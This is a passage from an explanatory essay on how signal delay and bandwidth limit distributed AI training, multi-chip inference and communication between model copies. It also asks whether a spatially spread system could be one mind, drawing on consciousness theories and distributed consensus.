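The merged models came close to synchronized ones in quality. With 9 billion parameters and eight groups, the merged model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the synchronized model. The merged models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters also scored lower on image tests, but this gap disappeared when the researchers trained models of those sizes on much more data. After further training to make the 5-billion-parameter model useful, the merged version scored lower than the synchronized one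 on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). Differences this large in both directions suggest that single test scores are a noisy measure of how merging affects quality.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company that planned a large synchronized run would reserve far more bandwidth. A more informative comparison is with the same method at a single location, which was about as fast as training across four regions. Distance added little delay because the exchanges between regions fitted within the time the chips spent computing.

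Never waiting can cause problems when some sites are much slower than others. *HeLoCo* (2026) points out that a slow site sends changes based on an old version of the model, which can make the merged model worse, and proposes a correction that takes the direction of each change into account. Google's own experiments show a related problem. A 2-billion-parameter model averaged 25.7 on image tests when the central program merged as soon as any one site was ready. The average rose to 37.0 when the program waited briefly for other sites to report, and to 37.6 when it always waited for all eight.

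### Training over the internet

Some smaller developers use these methods to pool computers that belong to different owners. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over such connections would take 5,000 years if the computers synchronized at every step.

The company Prime Intellect used less frequent merging to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 7 minutes merging. A signal in fibre could circle the world in about 0.2 seconds, so the speed of light accounted for almost none of those 7 minutes. By the end of 2025, another group, Covenant AI, was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

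The largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation. Epoch expects such runs to remain smaller than the largest training runs overall for the rest of the decade, mainly because their organizers will struggle to gather enough chips. It considers training at that scale over the internet technically feasible.

Reinforcement learning tolerates delay particularly well. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces the attempts that score best. The computers that generate the attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on attempts from more than 800 computers or groups of computers. As developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, distance between sites should become less of an obstacle.

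### Separate training, one model

The size argument predicts that a system with long delays will become more modular. Local-update training fits this prediction while it is running, because each site has a different model between merges. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes made by different sites are almost perpendicular to one another, except in the part of the model that represents individual tokens. Knowing the direction in which one site's model has moved therefore does little to help predict the direction in which another's has.

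Perpendicular changes partly cancel when averaged. With eight sites, the average is only about 35 per cent as long as each site's own change, so the researchers rescale it to the typical length. A plausible reason merging still works is that each change combines a small shared improvement with a lot of noise from the particular text that site processed. Averaging keeps the shared improvement and reduces the noise.

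The finished system has one set of parameters, and any site can run the whole model without the others. This holds even when the sites learn from different material. Douillard, Feng and colleagues grouped their training text by similarity and gave each site a different group, and the merged model performed about as well as one whose sites had received random samples. It would be hard to tell from the finished model alone that it had spent most of its training as several diverging copies.

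These methods are weak evidence for the prediction because developers chose them to cope with limited bandwidth and frequent hardware failures. Epoch's ten-gigawatt design also shows that sites thousands of kilometres apart could stay synchronized at every step if someone paid for the fibre. The experiments do show that a system can work as separate modules for long periods and still produce a single result. A system with permanently specialized parts would fit the prediction better. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues hope that low-bandwidth training will lead to something similar, with many small, loosely connected models spread around the world.

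### How long a delay merging can tolerate

Nobody has trained a model across distances where light delay is the main obstacle, but the experiments allow a rough estimate, which depends on whether the sites keep training while their messages travel.

If the sites keep training while their parameters are being merged, the merged parameters arrive late. With a 500-million-parameter model, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. If each step takes ten seconds, a ten-step delay lasts 100 seconds, whereas the longest signal delays on Earth are about a tenth of a second. Light travels 30 million kilometres in 100 seconds, nearly 80 times the distance to the Moon.

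If the sites stop and wait, the limit depends on how long they can usefully train alone. Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. Merging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9 per cent higher than merging every 50. At ten seconds per step, 1,000 steps take 2.8 hours. The table shows how much of their time two sites would lose if they trained for that long and then sent each other their changes, ignoring the time needed for transmission:

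| One-way delay | Distance at light speed | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km | 0.001% |
| 1.3 seconds | to the Moon | 0.01% |
| 17 minutes | across the Earth's orbit | 9% |
| 2.8 hours | 20 AU, slightly farther than from the Sun to Uranus | 50% |
| 28 hours | 200 AU | 91% |

At a delay of 2.8 hours, each site trains half the time, so two sites together process no more text than one site training without a break, and merging no longer helps. Eight sites would reach that point at a delay of about 19 hours, when each waits seven times as long as it trains. By this estimate, merging stops helping at a delay between a few hours and a day. The 28 hours in the last row is the time a signal takes to cross the smaller black-hole swarm considered by the Dyson Minds workshop, whose participants proposed rare synchronization for such delays. That swarm could train a shared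 model this way only if it had more than about eleven sites, or if its sites could train alone for much longer than 1,000 steps.

The 1,000-step figure comes from a 150-million-parameter model. Charles and colleagues found that infrequent merging harms larger models less, but they tested intervals of at most 300 steps. The length of a step matters just as much. With one-second steps, the break-even delay for two sites would fall from 2.8 hours to 17 minutes, while sites that took a day per step could be light-years apart.

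## Running a trained model across many chips

Sites training a shared model can work independently for hours between exchanges. A model writing an answer can tolerate much less delay, because it writes one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start.

A model processes all the tokens of a question in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, as *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) explains. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so one exchange between chips can serve millions of tokens, whereas during writing it serves only one token of each answer.

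A given delay can slow text generation far more than training. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, a training step for a 100-layer network contains 400 sequential exchanges. If each took an extra 5 milliseconds, a four-second step would last six seconds, assuming unlimited bandwidth. The same extra delay could make generating text thousands of times slower.

### Where the model is cut

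If a model has 100 layers, and its chips share the work of each layer and carry out two collective operations per layer, each token requires 200 exchanges in sequence. At one microsecond each, these exchanges take 0.2 milliseconds per token, so the model can write at most 5,000 tokens per second, even if everything else takes no time.

If half of the chips that share each layer were 1,000 kilometres from the other half, a signal in fibre would take about 5 milliseconds to cross between them. The two halves could send each other their partial results at the same time, so each exchange would take only one crossing, but the 200 crossings needed for each token would add up to a second. The model would then write at most one token per second, which is slower than the 4 to 7 tokens per second that people read.

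A designer could instead put the first 50 layers at one site and the last 50 at the other. The computation for each token then crosses between sites once, after layer 50, and the finished token must return to the first site before work on the next one can begin. The round trip adds about 10 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to at most 100 tokens per second.

Both designs use the same model over the same distance, but one needs 200 crossings per token and the other needs two. The size limit therefore depends on where the designer cuts the model. The table shows how far apart the two halves could be if signals in fibre took up all the available time:

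| Tokens per second | Both sites share every layer | One cut between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 km | 100,000 km |
| 100 | 10 km | 1,000 km |
| 1,000 | 1 km | 100 km |
| 10,000 | 100 m | 10 km |

Splitting a model between layers does not make a single answer faster, because the two groups of chips take turns, as in a training pipeline. Chips that share a layer work on it at the same time.

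Whether it is faster to split a model between layers or to split each layer across machines depends on the communication delay. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) shows this for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With ordinary network software, a small all-reduce took 143 microseconds. Splitting each layer requires 64 of these per token, or about 9.1 milliseconds in total, so splitting between layers was faster. Giving the machines direct access to each other's memory, without moving them closer together, reduced the all-reduce to 27 microseconds and the total to 1.7 milliseconds, which made splitting each layer faster.

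### Memory, equipment and light

Developers split layers across chips mainly to read memory faster. A GPU has to reread the parameters it uses for every token. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of parameters at two bytes each, and an H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second. If its memory could hold the model, one H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token. This delay comes from limited memory bandwidth, not distance. Ten GPUs can each read a tenth of the parameters, but then they have to exchange results.

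Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes this trade-off with a simple formula. If P is the number of GPUs, L the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, h the delay of one message between neighbouring GPUs, M the size of the parameters and B the memory bandwidth of one GPU, then

time per token = 2kLh(√P − 1) + M/(PB)

The first term is communication. It contains √P because large groups slice each matrix in both directions, so that only about √P GPUs take part in any one exchange. The second term is the time for reading memory. With four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond, the formula gives these results for Llama 3 70B:

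| GPUs | Reading memory | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model is fastest with 26 GPUs, and adding more slows it down. The curve has the same shape as the one for Karp and colleagues' supercomputer, where a job also has an optimal number of processors. In practice, speed would fall more gradually, because large groups of GPUs can use network layouts that need fewer successive messages.

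At the optimal number of GPUs, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20 per cent, while halving the number of layers without changing their width would cut that time roughly in half. Erdil concludes that latency limits how fast a model can generate text more than memory bandwidth does, at least when the text is short. With long texts, bandwidth becomes the main limit for most models, because the GPUs also have to reread a stored record of all the earlier tokens.

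Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, studied larger groups of chips with faster connections. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16 chips. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each token needs 378 exchanges. The table applies their formula to this model on 128 chips, with a text of 128,000 tokens. It separates out light travel by assuming three metres of fibre per exchange, roughly the width of the floor space for two cabinets:

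| Time per token | Current memory | Memory 7.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | 0.80 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Switching and waiting | 0.56 ms | 0.56 ms |
| Light travel | 0.006 ms | 0.006 ms |
| Total | 1.37 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Tokens per second | 730 | 1,480 |

Davies and colleagues give a figure of 743 tokens per second with current memory. The arithmetic overlaps with memory reading and uses at most 1 per cent of the chips' capacity. Memory 7.5 times faster only doubles the speed, because switching and waiting then take more than 80 per cent of the time. Light travel takes less than 1 per cent of the time in both cases. A signal could cross 300 metres of fibre in the 1.5 microseconds allowed for an exchange.

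The speed of light would matter more if the model wrote faster. To write 10,000 tokens per second, this model would have to complete each exchange in 0.26 microseconds, even if reading memory took no time. A signal travels about 50 metres through fibre in that time. Davies and colleagues expect hardware alone to reach more than 2,000 tokens per second, but they think 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

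Erdil's more detailed model gives a much lower maximum speed of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, even with a technique that roughly doubles the speed. This is mainly because it includes about 11 microseconds of fixed delay for each multiplication and the exchange that follows, based on Nvidia's standard software. With four of these per layer, the fixed delays alone add up to 5.4 milliseconds per pass.

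Measurements fall between the two assumptions. Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SiFAR*, timed a small all-reduce among eight H200 GPUs in one server at 5.11 microseconds. The GPUs spent 3.15 of those microseconds confirming that all eight were ready or had finished. Travel at the speed of light accounts for about a thousandth of the total.

The GPUs run the same operations in the same order, so after the first exchange they stay almost perfectly in step, and most of the confirmations are unnecessary. Taneja and colleagues made each GPU fetch the others' results immediately and check afterwards that the results had been ready. Together with two other changes, this reduced the all-reduce time to 2.44 microseconds and made Llama 3.1 8B run 18.6 per cent faster.

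Before these changes, going from one GPU to eight had cut the time per token only from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, and all-reduces took up 30 per cent of the 1.43 milliseconds. Other measurements of communication's share of writing time range from 11 per cent for all-reduces in *flash-comm* (2026) to between 30 and 40 per cent in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026).

Even without network delays, a single chip does not use its full memory bandwidth. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* that popular software used at most half of an H100's memory bandwidth when writing one text with a small model. Newer hardware will not automatically remove all of the delays that cause this. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, each GPU generation has two to three times the memory bandwidth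 of the last, but memory latency has not improved.

### The fastest systems of 2026

The fastest systems keep the parameters in memory on the processor chips themselves, which is much quicker to read but holds less. The table gives the speed that a single user sees:

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One server of Nvidia B200 GPUs | GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) | up to 500 |
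| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 |
| About 20 Cerebras wafers | Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | 981 |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs | gpt-oss | 1,000 |
| 256 Groq 3 LPX chips | Gemma 4 31B (31 billion parameters) | 3,431 |

The GLM-5 result is from SemiAnalysis, and the gpt-oss result is from Nvidia. The models differ too much in size for readers to rank the hardware from the table.

Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia announced was in full production in August 2026, splits each layer across many chips and is designed to reduce the switching delay. On most networks, chips have to request data, confirm that it is available and wait for a free link. According to Nvidia, the LPX software instead schedules every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the model starts. Each chip sends a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives. The system generated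 a median of 4,767 tokens per second on a set of coding questions.

Cerebras makes single chips from whole silicon wafers, each about the size of a dinner plate. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs. The company splits the model between layers, so the frequent exchanges inside a layer stay on one wafer. In August 2026 it began running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, in a similar way. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) explains that the parameters stay on the wafers while tokens flow from one wafer to the next. OpenAI says in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that the model runs up to 14 times as fast this way as on its standard service.

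The wafers in a design like this could sit far apart. If the 20 or so wafers for Kimi K2.6 stood in a ring with a kilometre of fibre between neighbours, one trip around the ring would add 0.1 milliseconds per token. A token now takes about one millisecond, so the model would lose at most about 9 per cent of its speed. If instead chips one kilometre apart had to exchange results 200 times per token, the signal delay would add a millisecond and halve the speed.

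### Speculative decoding, sparse experts and many users

Speculative decoding lets one pass through a large model produce several tokens. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, just as it processes the tokens of a question. If the large model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model does, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token from a corrected probability distribution. The resulting text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

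If each token has a probability a of being accepted and the draft contains g tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

At an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, which is typical in Erdil's tests, a draft of five tokens yields 3.4 tokens on average. Drafting also takes time, so the overall gain is smaller. In Erdil's model, drafting raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token.

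The model whose layers are split between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart would now produce an average of 3.4 tokens per second of signal travel, instead of one. Longer drafts would help less and less, since the average cannot exceed five at this acceptance rate. Each pass still needs all 200 exchanges, and the system cannot finalize the next draft until the accepted tokens of the last one are known.

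The drafting and checking models can also run on separate hardware. In one of Nvidia's configurations, the small drafting model runs on an LPX rack and the large checking model runs on a rack of GPUs, and only drafts and corrections pass between them. If the racks were 1,000 kilometres apart, waiting for each correction would add about 10 milliseconds per draft, or about 3 milliseconds per token.

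Mixture-of-experts models reduce a different delay, the time spent reading parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the hardware has about 30 times less to read when it serves a single user. But the token still goes through every layer in order. If the experts are on different chips, each layer needs one exchange to send the token to its experts and another to collect their results. Some chips may also receive more tokens than others, which makes the rest wait. *FLINT* (2026) identifies this imbalance as the main cause of synchronization delay in the systems it examines.

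Serving many users at once makes better use of the hardware, because chips can read a parameter once and apply it to every user's next token, but it slows each answer. For the two models that Taneja and colleagues tested, going from one user to 256 increased the time per token more than 3.5-fold, though total output can still grow up to 73-fold. Davies and colleagues find a similar trade-off for Llama 3 405B. On 128 chips, it can generate 743 tokens per second for one user, or 16,000 per second across many users who each get 42.

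Serving many users also makes distance easier to tolerate. When a model is split between layers, each site can process other users' tokens while one user's token is travelling. With enough users, a gap of 1,000 kilometres need not reduce total output, though each user still waits the extra 10 milliseconds per token. A company that wants to sell as many tokens as possible can therefore ignore delays that would seriously slow a long chain of reasoning.

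### Copies that exchange text

To apply more hardware to a task than one fast copy of a model can use, developers usually run many copies in parallel. Each copy fits in a few racks, has its own chain of thought, and works on part of the task, such as one module of a program. The copies send each other messages in ordinary text. Delay is only one of the factors that determine whether they form one agent.

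The time between messages determines how far apart the copies can be. Nvidia uses 5,000 tokens as an example of what a coding agent writes in one turn, including its reasoning. Suppose two copies each write that much, send each other the result and wait for it to arrive before they continue. The table shows how far apart they could be, with signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum:

| Tokens per second | Time to write 5,000 tokens | Distance that adds 10% | Distance that doubles the time |
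|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83 seconds | 2.5 million km | 25 million km |
| 100 | 50 seconds | 1.5 million km | 15 million km |
| 3,431 | 1.5 seconds | 44,000 km | 440,000 km |

According to Nvidia, the most popular coding agents run at about 60 tokens per second. At that speed, copies on the Earth and the Moon would spend less than 2 per cent of their time waiting for signals. At the speed of the LPX system, the delay to the Moon would nearly double the length of each turn. Even a message through fibre to the other side of the Earth, which takes about 0.1 seconds, would add 7 per cent. Faster models therefore have to be closer together to exchange messages as often per token.

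The distance also depends on how much work each copy can do between messages. If the copies exchanged messages every 50 tokens, every distance in the table would be 100 times shorter. If they worked for an hour between messages, a 10 per cent loss would allow six minutes of signal travel, enough to cover about 70 per cent of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Copies that exchange text can be so far apart because they communicate so rarely. In the model with 100 layers, chips that share the layers communicate a million times while they write 5,000 tokens, whereas the copies communicate once. The copies also send far less data. As plain text, 5,000 tokens take up about 20 kilobytes. Taneja and colleagues put the data in one exchange between chips at 4 to 8 kilobytes for most leading models, so a million exchanges involve at least 4 gigabytes. Much of that data consists of intermediate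 sums that another copy would not need. Still, each copy receives only what the others write down, and only at the end of a turn.

Running more copies of a model, like adding processors, cannot speed up a chain of dependent steps. A proof that needs 20 turns of 5,000 tokens, each building on the one before, still takes 1,000 seconds at 100 tokens per second, unless one copy finds a proof with fewer steps.

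## Whether a system with long delays is one mind or several

Whether AI copies that exchange text only once per turn form one mind depends on the kind of unity in question. A mind can have a single stream of experience, so that everything it sees and hears belongs to the same conscious moment. It can have a single, up-to-date set of beliefs, so that what one part learns is available to all the others. It can also have a single set of goals, which its parts pursue even when they can't communicate. A well-run company has shared goals and some shared beliefs, but few people think it has experiences of its own. The three kinds of unity tolerate very different delays.

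### A size limit from the coherence window

Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, derives a maximum size for a single mind from a condition that several theories of consciousness seem to share. The condition is that an experience is unified only if the parts behind it influence one another in both directions within a limited time, called the coherence window. The kernel is Sendall's term for the smallest group of parts that would satisfy a given theory. The longest round trip between any two parts of the kernel must fit within the window. Otherwise, the kernel no longer counts as one subject, even though every part still works.

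Most of the preprint is about black holes. When a system falls through an event horizon, the parts inside can receive signals from the parts outside but can never reply, so no window is long enough. The size limit for ordinary space is in a short passage among the open questions. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, Sendall gives a maximum of about 10⁷ to 10⁸ metres, based on the distance light travels in that time. But the condition requires a round trip, so the parts can be at most half as far apart:

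d ≤ cτ/2

where τ is the length of the window. This gives 15,000 kilometres for a window of 100 milliseconds and 75,000 kilometres for 500.

A round trip through fibre to the other side of the Earth takes 200 milliseconds, so a worldwide network would meet the condition with a 500-millisecond window but fail it with a 100-millisecond one. Sendall's claim that the limit is far larger than any system on Earth is therefore wrong for the shorter window.

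The choice of window matters more than this correction. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) reviews evidence that in humans a sensory experience takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to form, weak electrical stimulation of the cortex has to last up to 500 milliseconds before a person feels it, and a single conscious moment lasts at most two or three seconds. A three-second window would raise the limit to 450,000 kilometres, slightly more than the distance to the Moon.

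All these figures come from human brains, whose signals are slow. If a machine worked a million times faster and its window shrank in proportion, a 100-millisecond window would become 100 nanoseconds and the size limit would be 15 metres. A slower machine might have a longer window. Sendall allows the window to vary with the theory and the type of system, so someone has to justify a window before using the formula to calculate a size.

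The limit also applies only to the kernel, and a system can be much larger than its kernel. Sendall distinguishes theories in which the kernel is spread out from those in which it is so compact that delay hardly matters.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi's theory does not require anyone to choose a window in advance. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ, which measures how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. To calculate it, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, and feeds random signals into B from A's outputs. The variety of B's responses gives the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). After repeating this in the other direction, one looks for the division across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for their sizes. For that division,

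Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A camera sensor with a million light detectors can be in an enormous number of states, but its Φ is zero because the detectors do not affect one another.

Φ depends on how long one waits for the effects of a stimulus. If someone stimulated one half of a brain, nothing would have reached the other half after a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ would be zero. After 100 milliseconds it would be much higher. Waiting much longer would not raise it further, because the activity soon stops depending on the original stimulus. The relevant timescale is the one at which Φ is highest, which Tononi puts at tens to hundreds of milliseconds for the brain.

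The theory doesn't need Sendall's round trip, because its calculation treats the two directions separately and a signal has to cross the system only once in each. With the same time windows, the maximum distance would be the full 30,000 to 150,000 kilometres.

Modularity can divide a system, even one with many parts. Tononi simulated a network of 24 elements in three tightly connected modules that interacted little with each other. The modules formed three separate "complexes", integrated information theory's term for a system that can have its own experience, each with a Φ of 20 bits. When three groups of elements had strong connections in both directions, they formed a single main complex with a Φ of 61 bits. Distant patches of the cerebellum also hardly interact, which Tononi uses to explain why damage to it has little direct effect on consciousness, although it contains more neurons than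 the cerebral cortex. Long delays encourage designers to build systems from modules that interact little.

Suppose two computing clusters are one light-second apart, each running at a thousand cycles per second. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an assessment of the theory, explains that the theory's current measure compares the state of a whole system with its states one time step earlier and later. With a step of one millisecond, the clusters cannot affect each other, so the pair has no integrated information, though each cluster may have a lot. With a step of slightly more than a second, the pair can have some. But by then each cluster has gone through a thousand cycles, and its state may depend only weakly on the signal it received.

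In the 2004 version of the theory, complexes could overlap, so the pair could have a faint experience in addition to those of the clusters. Later versions rule this out. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) includes an exclusion postulate, under which only the most integrated of any overlapping candidates is conscious. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch apply the same rule to timescales. The 2022 preprint of the 2023 paper mentions steps from microseconds to minutes as candidates.

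If each cluster is more integrated than the pair, there are two minds and no larger one. If the pair is more integrated at its slower timescale, there is one slow mind, and the clusters have no experiences of their own. Delay makes two minds more likely but does not guarantee them. Researchers can calculate integrated information only for very small systems, so nobody can say whether a real pair of clusters would be one mind or two.

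Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, objects to the exclusion postulate. If a large election integrated slightly more information than a human brain, the postulate would imply that all the voters lost consciousness. A single extra postal vote could cause this, even though no voter would behave differently. Likewise, an engineer who improved one link in a swarm could in principle end the experiences of all its clusters without changing anything they did. This is a reason to doubt the postulate, and with it the claim that fast parts prevent a slow whole from being conscious.

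The theory sets no upper limit on integration. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) constructs networks that meet every requirement, including exclusion, and have arbitrarily large integrated information. But these are abstract networks of two-state units with no positions in space. In a physical version, the time step would have to grow with the network.

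### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, specialised processes in the brain do most of their work unconsciously. They compete to get their results into a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processes. A person is conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting.

Sendall includes this theory among those that require signals in both directions, but does not specify which parts have to reply. If only the workspace has to be unified, a compact core could have specialised processes almost anywhere. For example, a core on Earth could receive finished images from a processor on the Moon. The images would be 1.3 seconds old on arrival but could still be part of one experience, just as light that left a star years ago can be part of what a person sees now.

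The theory might instead require the specialised processes to receive a broadcast and respond to it before its content counts as conscious. A signal takes at least 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so the lunar processor's reply would arrive too late for a 500-millisecond window. Researchers would find it hard to distinguish between these readings with brain experiments, because a brain's workspace and specialised processes are only centimetres apart.

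### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres. Tononi took the results as evidence that each hemisphere has its own private experience after the operation. In a simulation of the operation, one large complex split into two smaller ones. A third complex included both hemispheres and an element that sent signals to both, but its Φ was much lower.

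Later work makes this less certain. The review *Split-Brain* points out that the evidence comes from a relatively small group of patients. Surgeons cut all the bundles of fibres between the hemispheres in some of them, but only the callosum in others. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments in which a split-brain patient failed to integrate visual information automatically and was unaware of the failure, but could still integrate it deliberately. The researchers conclude that the conscious mind remains unified while automatic processing is divided.

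*How to Live in the Moment* notes a dispute over whether such cases show any disunity of consciousness. If they do, the division might be in experience itself or only in which information is available for reasoning and report.

Split-brain patients lost most of the connections between their hemispheres, but the operation did not lengthen those that remained. A signal routed below the cortex still travels only a few centimetres, so it arrives well within any proposed time window. The evidence is therefore about how many connections a unified mind needs, and says little about how fast they must be. If the patient's conscious mind really was unified, a distributed system might manage with narrow links between its parts, but this would not help it cope with long delays.

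### Schwitzgebel's distributed minds

Schwitzgebel argues that a mind does not have to be in one piece. He imagines "supersquids" from another planet whose brains are spread across a thousand detachable limbs. The limbs can swim far apart while exchanging light signals, and the animals talk, write and philosophize as humans do. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists, who believe consciousness depends only on how matter is organized, should accept that supersquids are conscious. However, the delays between limbs in the same ocean are negligible, so the example shows only that a mind's parts can be separated when signals travel between them quickly.

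The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons. Schwitzgebel replies with a second example: planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours but who outwardly behave very much like us. He sees no principled reason to deny that they are conscious.

Signals that take hours to cross a planet are far slower than light, which covers about 7 AU in an hour. With light-speed signals, a machine with the same delay could be several times as wide as a Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. In the human brain, a signal can cross between the hemispheres 4 to 20 times along a typical axon in 100 to 500 milliseconds. If a conscious moment in the Dyson sphere took the same number of crossings, it would last between one and six hours. On this view, delay would slow the mind without dividing it.

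Schwitzgebel's most famous example is the United States, whose roughly 300 million inhabitants exchange a great deal of information and respond collectively to threats and opportunities. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer 2015) proposes a principle meant to rule out consciousness in such groups. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel answers that the principle seems ad hoc, may not exclude all existing groups, and would make a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

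An objection from the philosopher David Chalmers is more relevant to delay. Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might not be conscious because its abilities come mainly from what individual people can do and much less from their interactions. Schwitzgebel accepts that this could plausibly rule out consciousness in a creature run by two tiny people talking inside its head, but argues that Americans exchange far more information than those two would. AI copies that write thousands of tokens between messages are more like the two tiny people. Designers often respond to long delays by making parts communicate less, which weakens the case for a single group mind even if the delay itself does not.

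The argument relies on intuitions about imaginary aliens, and Schwitzgebel is not sure whether it shows that the United States is conscious or only that materialists need a theory that rules this out.

### Shared belief and agreement between distant parts

A system can have a shared body of belief without having experiences, as a bank's computers do when their records of how much money is in each account match. But if two parts of a system are a distance d apart, each part's latest information about the other is at least d/c old, so neither can have a fully current view of the whole.

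How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the facts change. The swarm at one parsec from a black hole could share an accurate figure for the black hole's mass, but a list of which machines were working would be up to 6.5 years out of date.

Parts that act on shared beliefs often have to agree on a single answer, such as which of two plans is in force. In 1985, the computer scientists Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if even one computer may fail, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement in a fully asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message or a computation may take. The other computers cannot tell whether a silent one has crashed or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they decide without it, it may have decided differently.

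The theorem shows that for any protocol that never lets the computers reach conflicting decisions, some possible sequence of delays keeps them from deciding at all. This does not imply that agreement is rare. The theorem applies when a delay has no known limit, for example because a queue might grow or a relay might break. Distance alone does not create this problem, because light delay is predictable. A reply from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds plus processing time. If the processing time also has a known maximum, a computer on Earth can eventually treat silence as a failure.

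Practical systems usually combine time limits with majority votes. They treat a computer that stays silent too long as failed, and the rest continue if they still form a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, which prevents conflicting decisions. If the network becomes unreliable enough, the system stops making decisions until conditions improve. Some protocols also use random choices, which can make it extremely unlikely that the system never reaches a decision.

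With majority voting, a decision also does not have to wait for the most distant part. Suppose a system has three sites on Earth, one on the Moon and one on Mars, and needs three votes for each decision. The sites on Earth can decide in a fraction of a second and inform the others later. The Mars site cannot decide anything without votes from elsewhere, and a signal takes about 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Earth and back.

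A broken link forces a further choice, which computer scientists describe with the CAP theorem. Each side can refuse some requests until the link is restored, or answer them and risk using out-of-date information. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* notes that systems can often avoid these difficulties by waiting long enough for failed parts to recover. But waiting limits how quickly a distributed mind can guarantee a response.

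AI agents sometimes act on incomplete beliefs even after the relevant message has arrived. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each member of a group a separate AI agent, and the agents arranged a shared food order or booking. One member had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, in 94 to 99 per cent of cases someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context in only 47 to 67 per cent. The final order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it was in the agent's context, and 19 to 36 per cent when it was not.

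The researchers then reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73 per cent of the failed cases succeeded with Claude Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when they were rerun without it. The check is a form of synchronization, and it adds little delay because the messages have already arrived. If messages took an hour to travel between agents, the check would also have to delay each order by at least an hour to catch those still in transit.

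### When a part has to act alone

Suppose something unexpected happens at a distant part of a system, which has a time T to respond. If it asks a coordinator at distance d for instructions, its report takes d/v to arrive, where v is the signal speed. The coordinator takes a time h to decide, and the answer takes another d/v to return. The part therefore has to act alone whenever

T < 2d/v + h

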